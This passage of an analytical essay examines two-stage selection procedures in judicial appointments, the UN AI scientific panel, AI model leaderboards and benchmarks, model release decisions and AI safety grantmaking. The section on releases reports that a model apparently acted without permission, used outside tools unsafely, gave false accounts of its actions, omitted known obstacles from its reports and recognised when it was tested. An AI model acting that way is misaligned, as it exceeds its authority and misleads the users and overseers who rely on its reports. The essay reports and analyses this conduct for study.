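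Which side is right may depend on who sits on the commission. Missouri's commission for its higher courts has seven members. Lawyers elect three, the governor appoints three who are not lawyers, and the seventh is a judge of the state's Supreme Court. The commission sends the governor three names. In Florida, the governor appoints all nine members of each commission but must choose four of them from the Florida Bar's nominees.

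If each commission chooses every name on its list by majority vote, the three lawyers and the judge in Missouri could fill the list without any votes from the governor's appointees. The governor would then be choosing from a list made by a bloc with its own preferences, as in the game-theoretic models. In Florida, a governor who has been in office long enough will have appointed every commissioner. If the commissioners share the governor's views, the list hardly limits the final choice, and the procedure is close to direct appointment.

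Both states count as using merit selection, so a study that compares merit-selection states with states that elect their judges averages over quite different divisions of power. To find the effect of a commission's make-up, a researcher would have to compare commissions with different kinds of members, or follow a state that changed the make-up of its commission and nothing else.

In *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality*, Ash and MacLeod (2016) studied state supreme courts from 1947 to 1994, when some states made judicial elections less partisan and others gave experts a role in selecting judges. They measured the quality of judges' work by how often later opinions cited it.

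Judges who joined a court before a reform could serve alongside judges who joined after it. Ash and MacLeod used this overlap to compare judges who had similar cases and the same current incentives. Judges selected by non-partisan methods did better work, on this measure, than those who had won partisan elections.

Non-partisan elections, which have no commission or shortlist, are among the methods that did better. The improvement may therefore come from weakening the parties rather than from splitting the decision in two. The result also doesn't show what would happen if Missouri gave the governor more seats.

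States choose when to reform, so the comparison is reliable only if, without the reform, the quality of new judges would have followed the same trend as in other states. If a state introduced a commission just as better lawyers were growing interested in becoming judges, the comparison would overstate the commission's effect.

Evidence on trial judges in Arizona favours elections. The state's largest counties use commissions and the others elect their judges. In 2,919 cases heard by 176 judges, appeal courts overturned the elected judges less often, even after adjustments for differences in the cases and the judges. But a small county may have different lawyers and litigants from a large city, and the adjustments are unlikely to capture all of those differences.

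Arizona's result doesn't directly contradict Ash and MacLeod's, because the two rely on different measures, which may not improve together. Ash and MacLeod used citations, which indicate how useful other judges find a supreme court judge's reasoning. Arizona's result is based on reversal rates, which measure how often a trial judge's decisions are overturned on appeal.

### Who loses at which stage

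Comparisons between systems treat the commission and the governor as a single unit. Goelzhauser's *Does Merit Selection Work?* (2022) examines them separately, using public records requests to find out who applied, whom the commissions listed and whom the governors appointed. Both commissions and governors seemed to select for certain qualifications, and partisanship mattered at both stages. Women were at a disadvantage at the commission stage.

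An invented example shows why it helps to know the stage at which a gap between men and women arises. Suppose a commission shortlists 40% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, and the governor then appoints a quarter of the shortlisted men and a quarter of the shortlisted women.

| | Men | Women | Women's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Listed | 24 | 8 | 25% |
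| Appointed | 6 | 2 | 25% |

The governor treated the men and women on the lists alike, but someone who saw only the eight appointments might blame the governor for the shortage of women. Pressing the governor to appoint more women could help a little, but the lists include only eight women. Changing how the commission screens applicants would help more.

Partisanship at the commission stage is harder to interpret. A commission might list members of the governor's party because its own members prefer them. It might expect the governor to refuse anyone else and not want to waste places on the list. Or it might surround its favourite with people the governor likes even less, as the nominator does in the theory. Party can affect who is listed in all three cases, so the records aren't enough to identify the motive.

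They also omit the lawyers who never applied. In the same example, the women might expect harsh treatment, so that only the strongest 20 of the 40 apply. If the commission lists eight of them, it lists 40% of the female applicants, the same share as for the men. That looks fair, but these women are stronger on average than the men and should probably have been listed at a higher rate. Data on qualifications can correct for this only to the extent that the women's strengths show up in their applications.

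Researchers can compare the education and careers of applicants whom the commission or the governor rejects with those of the successful ones. But they can't see how the rejected applicants would have judged the same cases, which is also the difficulty with the losing candidate in São Paulo. Records are therefore fairly good evidence of which kinds of people get through each stage, but much weaker evidence that the person who got through was the best available.

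### Forty names for forty seats

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who write an annual assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The shortlist for those 40 seats had exactly 40 names.

The member states considered several ways of sharing the choice before settling on this one. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the March 2025 proposal, and CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the May proposal. The third proposal comes from a June version of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

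| Draft | Who would choose |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, and the Assembly elects 40 advisers |
| May 2025 | A committee of 20 appoints the 40 members; the Secretary-General picks ten of the committee, and a new body of member states elects the other ten |
| June 2025 | The Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40, and the Assembly appoints them |

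The UN General Assembly adopted the final version by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), drops the word "closed" but keeps a list of 40 candidates for 40 seats. It requires the Secretary-General to balance the list by region and gender, allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation, and bars UN employees from serving.

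The call for candidates was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *FAQ* puts the number of applications at over 2,600, from more than 140 countries. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, sent the Assembly his 40 names early in 2026, so the first stage removed about 98.5% of the applicants. The first stage in Cambridge removed a similar share, but it still left residents with a choice to make, while the second stage at the UN removed nobody.

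The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. Paraguay and the United States, which had asked for the vote, voted against. The US representative objected to the panel itself rather than to particular members, calling the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate.

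Ukraine supported the creation of the panel but had serious reservations about one member, an expert whom Russia had nominated. Its representative cited a possible conflict of interest, because the expert reportedly helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine abstained. The vote was on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not have voted against that expert without also voting against the other 39.

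The list had only as many names as seats, so the Assembly could only accept or reject it as a whole. A state that likes 39 of the members and dislikes one will accept the list unless its objection to that one outweighs both its support for the others and its wish to avoid delay. The resolution contains no procedure for a refused list, so a refusal could have delayed the panel's first report, which was due in Geneva in July, less than five months after the vote.

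The Secretary-General therefore needed only a list that met the resolution's conditions and that enough states preferred to having no panel yet, not the 40 people the Assembly liked best. The member states had exercised most of their power the previous August, when they wrote those conditions. A chooser who can only accept or refuse does better by announcing in advance what is acceptable, as Kleinberg and Kleinberg found for a single nominator.

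Adding a few names would have changed little if the Secretary-General had known the Assembly's ranking of all 2,600 applicants and wanted to get his own way. He could have sent 45 names, including the five applicants the Assembly liked least, and it would have struck those five out. By the rule for several winners, he would still have got his 40 favourites from among the Assembly's top 2,595. The extra names would have given the Assembly real influence only if he had honestly listed 45 people he thought suitable. The states could then have dropped the five they trusted least.

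The argument for a single vote on the whole list is that balance depends on the group as a whole. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with members from all five UN regions. If the Assembly had removed individuals one at a time, each removal could have upset that balance, and states might have traded votes to protect their own nationals. A longer list could avoid this if the Secretary-General offered alternatives within each region and field, so that the Assembly would replace anyone it rejected with a similar candidate.

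## Selecting AI models for ranking, purchase and release

People who choose among AI models usually start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can mark cheaply. The models that do well go on to a more expensive evaluation, such as a trial on the buyer's own work, expert testing or a user vote. Who controls each stage depends on the purpose of the selection.

| Purpose | Candidates | First stage | Second stage |
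| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | Versions of a new model | The developer decides which to enter | Users vote |
| Purchase | Models on sale | The buyer compares benchmark scores | The buyer tries out a few |
| Release | Versions in development | The developer puts one forward | The developer accepts or refuses it |

### Dropped candidates and overrated winners

Benchmark scores depend partly on luck. If a model would answer 80% of all questions of a certain kind correctly, its scores on tests of 100 such questions have a standard deviation of four points, so about a third of the scores are more than four points too high or too low.

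Suppose ten models take a test with errors of this size. One is really four points better than the other nine, which are equally good. (The figures in this example and the next are plain arithmetic and assume independent, normally distributed errors.)

| Models that go on to a trial | Chance that the best one is among them |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 34% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 82% |

A shortlist of three leaves out the best model about one time in three, and then no trial of the shortlist, however careful, can select it.

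The other error concerns the winner's score. Suppose every model has a true score of 80, so that only luck separates them.

| Models tested | Winner's average score | Its average score on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0 | 80 |
| 2 | 82.3 | 80 |
| 10 | 86.2 | 80 |
| 27 | 88.0 | 80 |
| 50 | 89.0 | 80 |

Picking the winner does no harm here because the models are equally good, but relying on its score does, for example when comparing it with the score of a model tested only once. If the models differ, part of the winner's lead is real. For example, if their true scores also have a standard deviation of four points, half of the winner's lead over the average remains on new questions.

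### Private entries on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each language model has a fixed strength and that the gap between two models' strengths determines how often one beats the other. On the Elo scale, also used in chess, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

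Developers often end up with several versions of a model that are about equally good overall but have different strengths. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies tested many such versions on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names and published only the best. Their data cover two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. To count the anonymous versions, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site in the first three months of 2025.

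They found 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that process images. University laboratories had none. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.)

Private testing gives a developer more power as a nominator. Each published model gets one place in the ranking, much as each research group in Faliszewski and colleagues' example nominates one person for head of department. But a developer with many private entries can test its possible nominees on the voters who will decide the result, while a rival with one entry has to guess which version they will like.

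Suppose developer A privately tests 27 versions and publishes the one with the highest score, while developer B enters only one. If all 28 are equally good and A keeps its private test score, A ranks above B 27 times out of 28, because each version is equally likely to score highest. If A's entry were scored on new votes instead, A would rank above B only half the time.

Now suppose the versions differ in quality, A's are no better than B's on average, and the votes measure quality perfectly. A again ranks above B 27 times out of 28. This time A would keep its lead if new votes were collected, because its entry really is better than B's. In both cases A has the advantage because it could test more versions, but its lead is due to luck in the first case and a real difference in quality in the second.

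Private entries also give a developer data, because it sees the requests that visitors send to its models. When Singh and colleagues went from one version to three, their share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data, and raising that data from none to 70% of the training mixture increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from such requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how the model would do in a vote among people.

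### How many points private testing is worth

Singh and colleagues estimated the advantage by simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

Arena's operators reply that these numbers depend entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. They also argue, in *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation mixes up luck, which shrinks as votes accumulate, with developers finding a version that people really prefer, which benchmarks are partly meant to help them do. They estimate that luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, enough for a model to win about 52% of its contests against an equally good one.

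Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the site itself. They entered the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena points out that the gap between the identical entries is well within the margin of error, but a developer allowed to publish the higher score still gains from this kind of error. If the margins of about 21 points either way are the usual 95% margins, they imply a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. The best of 27 identical entries would then score about 22 points too high on average, or about 12 with three times as many votes.

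Luck alone could therefore plausibly explain Arena's figure, but a gain of 100 points would require real differences between the versions. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model may partly reflect a real difference, though their margins of error overlap slightly.

Arena's defence of private testing works only if the public gets the version that won the votes, which did not happen with Llama 4. The site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten their rules.

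### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every private version and to cap how many a developer can test at once, suggesting three. Arena answered that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. But permission to test 27 versions is of little use to a laboratory that can afford to train only one. Arena also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that large companies enter more versions because they develop more, and that it had helped Cohere test nine versions since January 2025.

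The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions privately and state no cap. Developers get the results privately and can withdraw a version during the test. If they later release a model that they tested anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. The rules don't specify how many votes are enough. In its first reply, Arena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, and only when a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel.

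A developer that wants a score shortly before release must also confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* already contained this condition. Under that version, developers could also choose the standing instructions for a public model during testing, an option the current version no longer mentions.

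New votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, and the written confirmation deals with the problem that arose with Llama 4. Neither limits how many versions a developer can try before nominating one.

### A screen that rejects correct answers

More votes or questions reduce random error, but they don't correct a faulty benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems. In each, the model reads a description of a bug in a real open-source program and has to fix it without seeing the tests that the fix must pass. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 after engineers checked 1,699 problems from an older one, and developers widely used it to measure progress.

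OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for at least 59.4% of the 138.

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One test called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed.
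- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One set of tests covered three faults, although the description asked for a repair of only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

OpenAI audited these problems because a strong model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the leading models had almost no room left to show a difference.

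Some models had prior knowledge of the test problems. The problems and their solutions come from public code that AI companies use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while solving one of them it recalled when the program's developers had added the option that the tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem description for at least some problems.

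A buyer who uses such a benchmark to make a shortlist may exclude the model that is better at programming. Suppose that the other 418 problems are sound, and that one of two hypothetical models has memorized 31 of the faulty ones.

| | Sound problems solved | Faulty problems solved | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 376 of 418 | 0 of 82 | 75.2% |
| Model B | 355 of 418 | 31 of 82 | 77.2% |

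Model A scores five points higher on the problems that test programming but is two points lower in the ranking. Repeating the test would give the same order.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less evidence that models had seen the answers and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. But *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The known share in SWE-bench Verified is lower, at 16%, but OpenAI never audited 362 of that benchmark's problems. Buyers who switched to SWE-bench Pro may therefore have less trouble with memorised answers but just as much with bad tests.

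### Which criteria a buyer applies first

A public body buying an AI system normally uses more criteria than a leaderboard does, and it may be able to check only some of them before a trial. In one hypothetical purchase, benchmark results count for 40% of the final mark, a trial on the buyer's own cases for 40% and price for 20%. Each bidder gets up to 100 points on each criterion.

| Bidder | Benchmark | Trial | Price | Weighted total |
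| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 60 | 40 | 68 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 60 | 74 |
| C | 80 | 90 | 80 | 84 |

The buyer can try out only two systems. If it shortlists by the benchmark alone, it tests A and B and buys B, although C would have won by ten points. The published weights would be misleading, because a criterion weighted at 40% has excluded a bidder that was better on the other 60%.

The buyer already knows the prices from the bids, so it could count them in the first stage at no extra cost. The weighted marks for benchmark and price together are 44 for A, 46 for B and 48 for C. The buyer would then try out B and C, and C would win.

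Trial scores also depend partly on luck. If a buyer tests three systems on 100 cases each and all have a true score of 80%, the winner will score about 83% on average. A contract that promises 83% may therefore be impossible to keep, and it would be safer to base the promise on a second set of cases that were not used to make the choice.

### Release as a list of one

When a developer decides whether to release a model, the shortlist often contains only one model, so the second stage can only accept or reject it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to introduce GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, in October 2026. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release the model.

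Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, based on The Wall Street Journal's report, says that in internal tests the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave a false account of its actions. It was more deceptive in these tests than its predecessor.

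According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models. The release decision therefore depended on how much weight OpenAI gave to each kind of failure, as in a purchase with several criteria.

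OpenAI both put the model forward and turned it down. The press accounts say that Jain explained the decision, but not who proposed the release, who made the final choice or whether anyone disagreed. They also give no test scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its responsibilities seriously but argues that such a decision should not be left to a private company. The two stages divide power only if different parties control them. A safety team inside a company can have real power only as long as the people who want to sell the model respect the team's refusals. Kleinberg and Kleinberg recommend announcing the threshold. If the company keeps it secret, nobody outside can check whether the company has followed it.

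A refusal also doesn't end the process. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI intended to train the same base model further and use it for later models in the GPT-6 series. A developer can then submit one version after another until one passes. If the tests wrongly pass an unacceptable version 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five unacceptable versions passes is 41%. Nothing in the reports suggests that this happened at OpenAI, but a second stage that judges candidates one at a time until one passes has this weakness whenever its tests are imperfect.

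Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after rejecting GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's own assessment that the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

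That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1. The new model may have the fault to a much smaller degree, or OpenAI may have decided that its other safeguards were now strong enough. Without comparable scores for the two models, neither explanation can be ruled out.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, some versions will pass that should have failed, and repeating the tests won't reveal the error.

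## Selecting AI safety research proposals

Funders of AI safety research have to judge proposals for work that nobody has done yet, and several ask for a short version first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published its procedure in some detail. So have Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype.

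### Eight hundred applications in a week

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, which uses money from governments, charities and companies to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60. The first stage removed about 87% of the applications, and the second about 41% of the rest.

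Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, which AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and whether the team was likely to deliver. AISI's *How to apply* scheduled one week for judging these, from 10 to 17 September 2025. At half an hour each, 800 applications would take 400 hours, or a full week's work for ten people. AISI allowed three to five weeks to decide on the full proposals, although there were only 101.

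Between the two stages, each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks improving the proposal with a Research Sponsor. In the theory of nominators and choosers, a candidate is equally good at both stages, but here the proposals change, so the best applications are not always the best ones to shortlist. A proposal with a strong idea and a muddled budget may deserve a place more than a polished but ordinary proposal, because a sponsor can help fix a budget in four weeks. Sponsors may also grow attached to the proposals they helped write, which is a good reason for AISI's rule that the final panel must be independent of the sponsors.

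Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and each funder could also score them by its own criteria. AISI doesn't explain how it combined these scores. The funders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million. These companies build or sell the kind of system the research is about, so they have an interest in which proposals win. The published figures can't show whether that affected the result.

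When it announced the grants, AISI said a second round would open in the summer. But in August 2026, AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes.

### One grantmaker at both stages

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy invited applications for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million over five months. Applicants first sent 300 words, and staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Staff asked promising applicants for a research plan, timeline and budget, and aimed to decide within about two months of receiving them. They told some applicants to revise their 300 words and try again.

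The same organisation controlled both stages, so the procedure saved attention but did not divide power. It also reduced the effort of applying. Open Philanthropy asked people to have a low bar for sending in an idea, partly to learn how much demand there was for funding.

Some of the selection happened before anyone applied. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in its call for proposals, starred its favourites, and warned that it would set a high bar for work on "conceptual clarity" about AI risks, new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, and more transparent model designs. It acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. A researcher with an unusual idea might have read the list and decided not to apply, and would then not appear in any record of rejected applications.

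The call closed in April 2025, and the funder's successor, Coefficient Giving, now works differently. Most of its grants come from its own research and not from applications, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled from public information. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The organisation approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

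A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. As in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, that person can only accept or refuse the one candidate offered. The two presumably want much the same thing, so the greater risk is that both will overlook better projects, rather than that the investigator will hide them. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, which explains why it removed steps. A second opinion from someone who had looked at other projects would take more of that time.

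### Speculators and recommenders

SFF's first stage is unusual because the people who screen applications can also give money. Tallinn or an SFF adviser appoints "speculators", who approve quick payments called Speculation Grants. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules, an applicant who gets one is guaranteed a place in the main evaluation. A second group, the recommenders, can add other applications, but they rarely do. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. (That doesn't mean that 95% of applicants get one, since those who don't are mostly never evaluated.)

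SFF later deducts the Speculation Grant from whatever the project wins in the main evaluation. If the project wins less than the grant, it keeps the full grant. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) records $520,000 in Speculation Grants for the Secure AI Project, for which the main evaluation recommended only $383,000. Across the round, these differences totaled $590,000. Unlike an ordinary nominator, who can only put a candidate on the list, a speculator can guarantee it some funding whatever the choosers think.

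In the second stage, recommenders must skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but they don't have to evaluate each one fully. An application that interests no recommender on a first reading is probably eliminated, and there is no published figure for how many are eliminated this way.

| | AISI | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | SFF, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage | Expression of interest | 300 words | Request for a Speculation Grant |
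| Who screens | AISI | Its own staff | Speculators |
| Who decides | Expert reviewers, a board and the funders | Its own staff | Twelve recommenders and Tallinn |
| Applications | Over 800 | Not given | Not given |
| Invited or evaluated | 101 | Not given | Not given |
| Grants | 60 | Not given | 89 |
| Money | £27 million | $40 million planned | $34.33 million |

The figure of 89 grants comes from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that about $29 million of SFF's total went to AI. For 2026, SFF again planned to use twelve recommenders in its main round. It expected to announce the results of that round in September and the results of three themed rounds (climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement) by the end of November.

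### How the S-process allocates money

SFF's recommenders don't vote on a list. They use a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process".

1. Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do at each project, depending on how much the project has already received. The first $100,000 might pay for a researcher, while the fifth might add little.
2. The recommenders discuss the projects and revise their estimates.
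3. The funder makes similar estimates for the recommenders, stating how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. A program uses all these estimates to simulate many ways of delegating the money and works out an amount for each project.
5. The funder can adjust the result. In 2025 Tallinn made some final changes.

An invented example shows the effect of the funder's estimates. In this simplified version of the program, the funder hands out $300,000 in three equal parts. Each part goes to the recommender the funder values most at that point, who gives it to the project where it would do the most good. Three recommenders, Ana, Ben and Cora, have scored three projects.

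| | X, first $100,000 | X, second | Y, first | Y, second | Z, first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Cora | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 6.3 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The funder gives Ana a value of 10 for directing a first $100,000 and 7 for directing a second. Ben's values are 8 and 4, and Cora's are 6 and 3. The three highest values are Ana's 10, Ben's 8 and Ana's 7. Ana gives her first $100,000 to X, Ben gives his to Y, and Ana gives her second to X, so Z gets nothing.

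Now the funder raises Cora's first value from 6 to 9 and changes nothing else. The three highest values are Ana's 10, Cora's 9 and Ben's 8, so each recommender directs $100,000. Cora gives hers to Z, which Ana and Ben think is almost worthless. If the funder had allocated the money by average score, X would have received that $100,000.

SFF wants this result, and says in its announcement that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody likes. No recommender has a veto. In 2025, two or more recommenders publicly disowned the grant to a company called Ovelle Bio, which was still recommended for $667,000. Favouring projects with one enthusiast makes some sense for research, since the projects that turn out to matter most may look odd to most reviewers, and the funder loses only one grant if the enthusiast is wrong. It makes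 less sense if a project could do serious harm, because one recommender who fails to see the danger can be enough to get it funded.

The method also has the opposite weakness, because a project that every recommender ranks second may get nothing, like a compromise candidate when each nominator has a single vote. To address this, SFF adds a Synthetic Mean Recommender, an artificial thirteenth participant that uses the average of the twelve people's estimates. The research organisation FAR AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from this synthetic recommender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from the three recommenders on SFF's Freedom Track, a panel meant especially to find projects that prevent concentrations of authority.

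The actual division of money between recommenders was very uneven in 2025.

| Recommenders | Expected | Recommended | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track (six people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | 44% |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | 41% |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | 5% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | | $3.58 million | 10% |

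Only $1.11 million went to applications that targeted freedom alone, so the Freedom Track recommenders spent most of their money on other kinds of work. Tallinn may have trusted their judgement more than he expected to, or they may have seen more value in large grants than the others did, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

A recommender may also be tempted to hide her interest in a popular project and let somebody else pay for it. *Lightcone Commons*, which introduces a platform that uses the S-process for several funders at once, describes a partial remedy. Participants who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to the money they are giving away. If one is giving away $200,000 and another $100,000, they pay $60,000 and $30,000 towards a $90,000 project. But the second participant could still save $30,000 by pretending not to want the project, if the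 first would then pay the whole cost.

### The same people in several places

SFF's recommenders change from round to round, but some return. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz on the Freedom Track and Irene Solaiman on the Fairness Track, and all three served on the same tracks in 2025. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, mentions in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has taken part in SFF four times and will be an evaluator in the new platform's first round, which was expected to give away about $20 million. An applicant who is rejected by one of these funders and applies to the other may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it seems.

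Lightcone Commons and SFF also have financial links. Oliver Habryka, who announced Lightcone Commons, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which SFF recommended for $1,311,000 in its 2025 round. Tallinn is one of the new platform's first funders. Evaluators earn 2% of the money directed through them. This pays them for work that funders often get free, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what funders already like, because funders can choose whose evaluations to follow.

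Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were both on the Main Track in the round that supported it, but this overlap doesn't prove favouritism. Only $46,000 of MIRI's money came from that track, which had four other members, so there is no sign in the figures that the two favoured their own organisation. However, the announcement contains no rule on conflicts of interest, and three of the twelve recommenders remained anonymous. Anonymity lets recommenders be frank about people they may have to work with, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether those three favoured their own organisations.

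### What a hurried first reading can miss

All these procedures depend on how well reviewers can judge a proposal from a short description. One sign of this is how far two reviewers agree about the same proposal. Suppose a quarter of the variation in a reviewer's scores comes from real differences in quality and the rest from errors that other reviewers don't share. Two reviewers' scores then have a correlation of 0.25. (The figure is only an illustration, because AISI doesn't report how far its reviewers agreed.)

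With AISI's numbers, 800 applications, a shortlist of 101 and 60 grants, normally distributed scores give roughly the following results.

| How the shortlist is made | Of the 60 best, on the shortlist | Funded, if 60 of the 101 are then drawn by lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By lot | 8 | 5 |
| One reviewer per application | 25 | 15 |
| Average of three reviewers | 36 | 21 |
| Average of nine reviewers | 47 | 28 |

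With one reviewer per application, the shortlist leaves out 35 of the 60 best proposals. A final panel that made no mistakes could fund all 25 that remain, ten more than a lottery would. With three reviewers per application instead of one, a lottery would fund six more of the best proposals. So if money for reviewing is short, some of the effort spent judging full proposals might do more good at the first stage, where a week's reading determines most of the outcome.

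The comparison somewhat understates the value of the second stage, because AISI's full proposals contain information that the first applications lack, and the sponsors improve them. It also matters little if a panel funds the 61st-best proposal instead of the 60th. But the table does show that a lottery is reasonable when reviewers can clearly identify a few excellent proposals and a few poor ones, and the scores of the rest differ mainly by luck. A funder can decide on the clear cases first and draw lots among the rest.

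A language model could supply extra readings cheaply. Elkind and colleagues suggest that voting bodies may accept machine learning more readily for shortlisting than for the final decision. They also suggest that a well-documented program might even be more transparent than current practice. But the calculation assumes independent errors, so nine readings by the same model would not count as nine reviewers.

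No published study seems to have tested a two-stage rule on AI safety proposals against a single-stage call or a lottery. The three funders report what they funded but not how the rejected projects would have done. A funder could begin to find out by also funding a few randomly chosen applications that it rejected at the first stage. If experts later judged the work without knowing which projects had been rejected, and found those projects about as good as the rest, the first stage would be adding little. With five such grants, a funder could detect only a very large difference, so the test would probably need several rounds.

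### When researchers carry out the ideas

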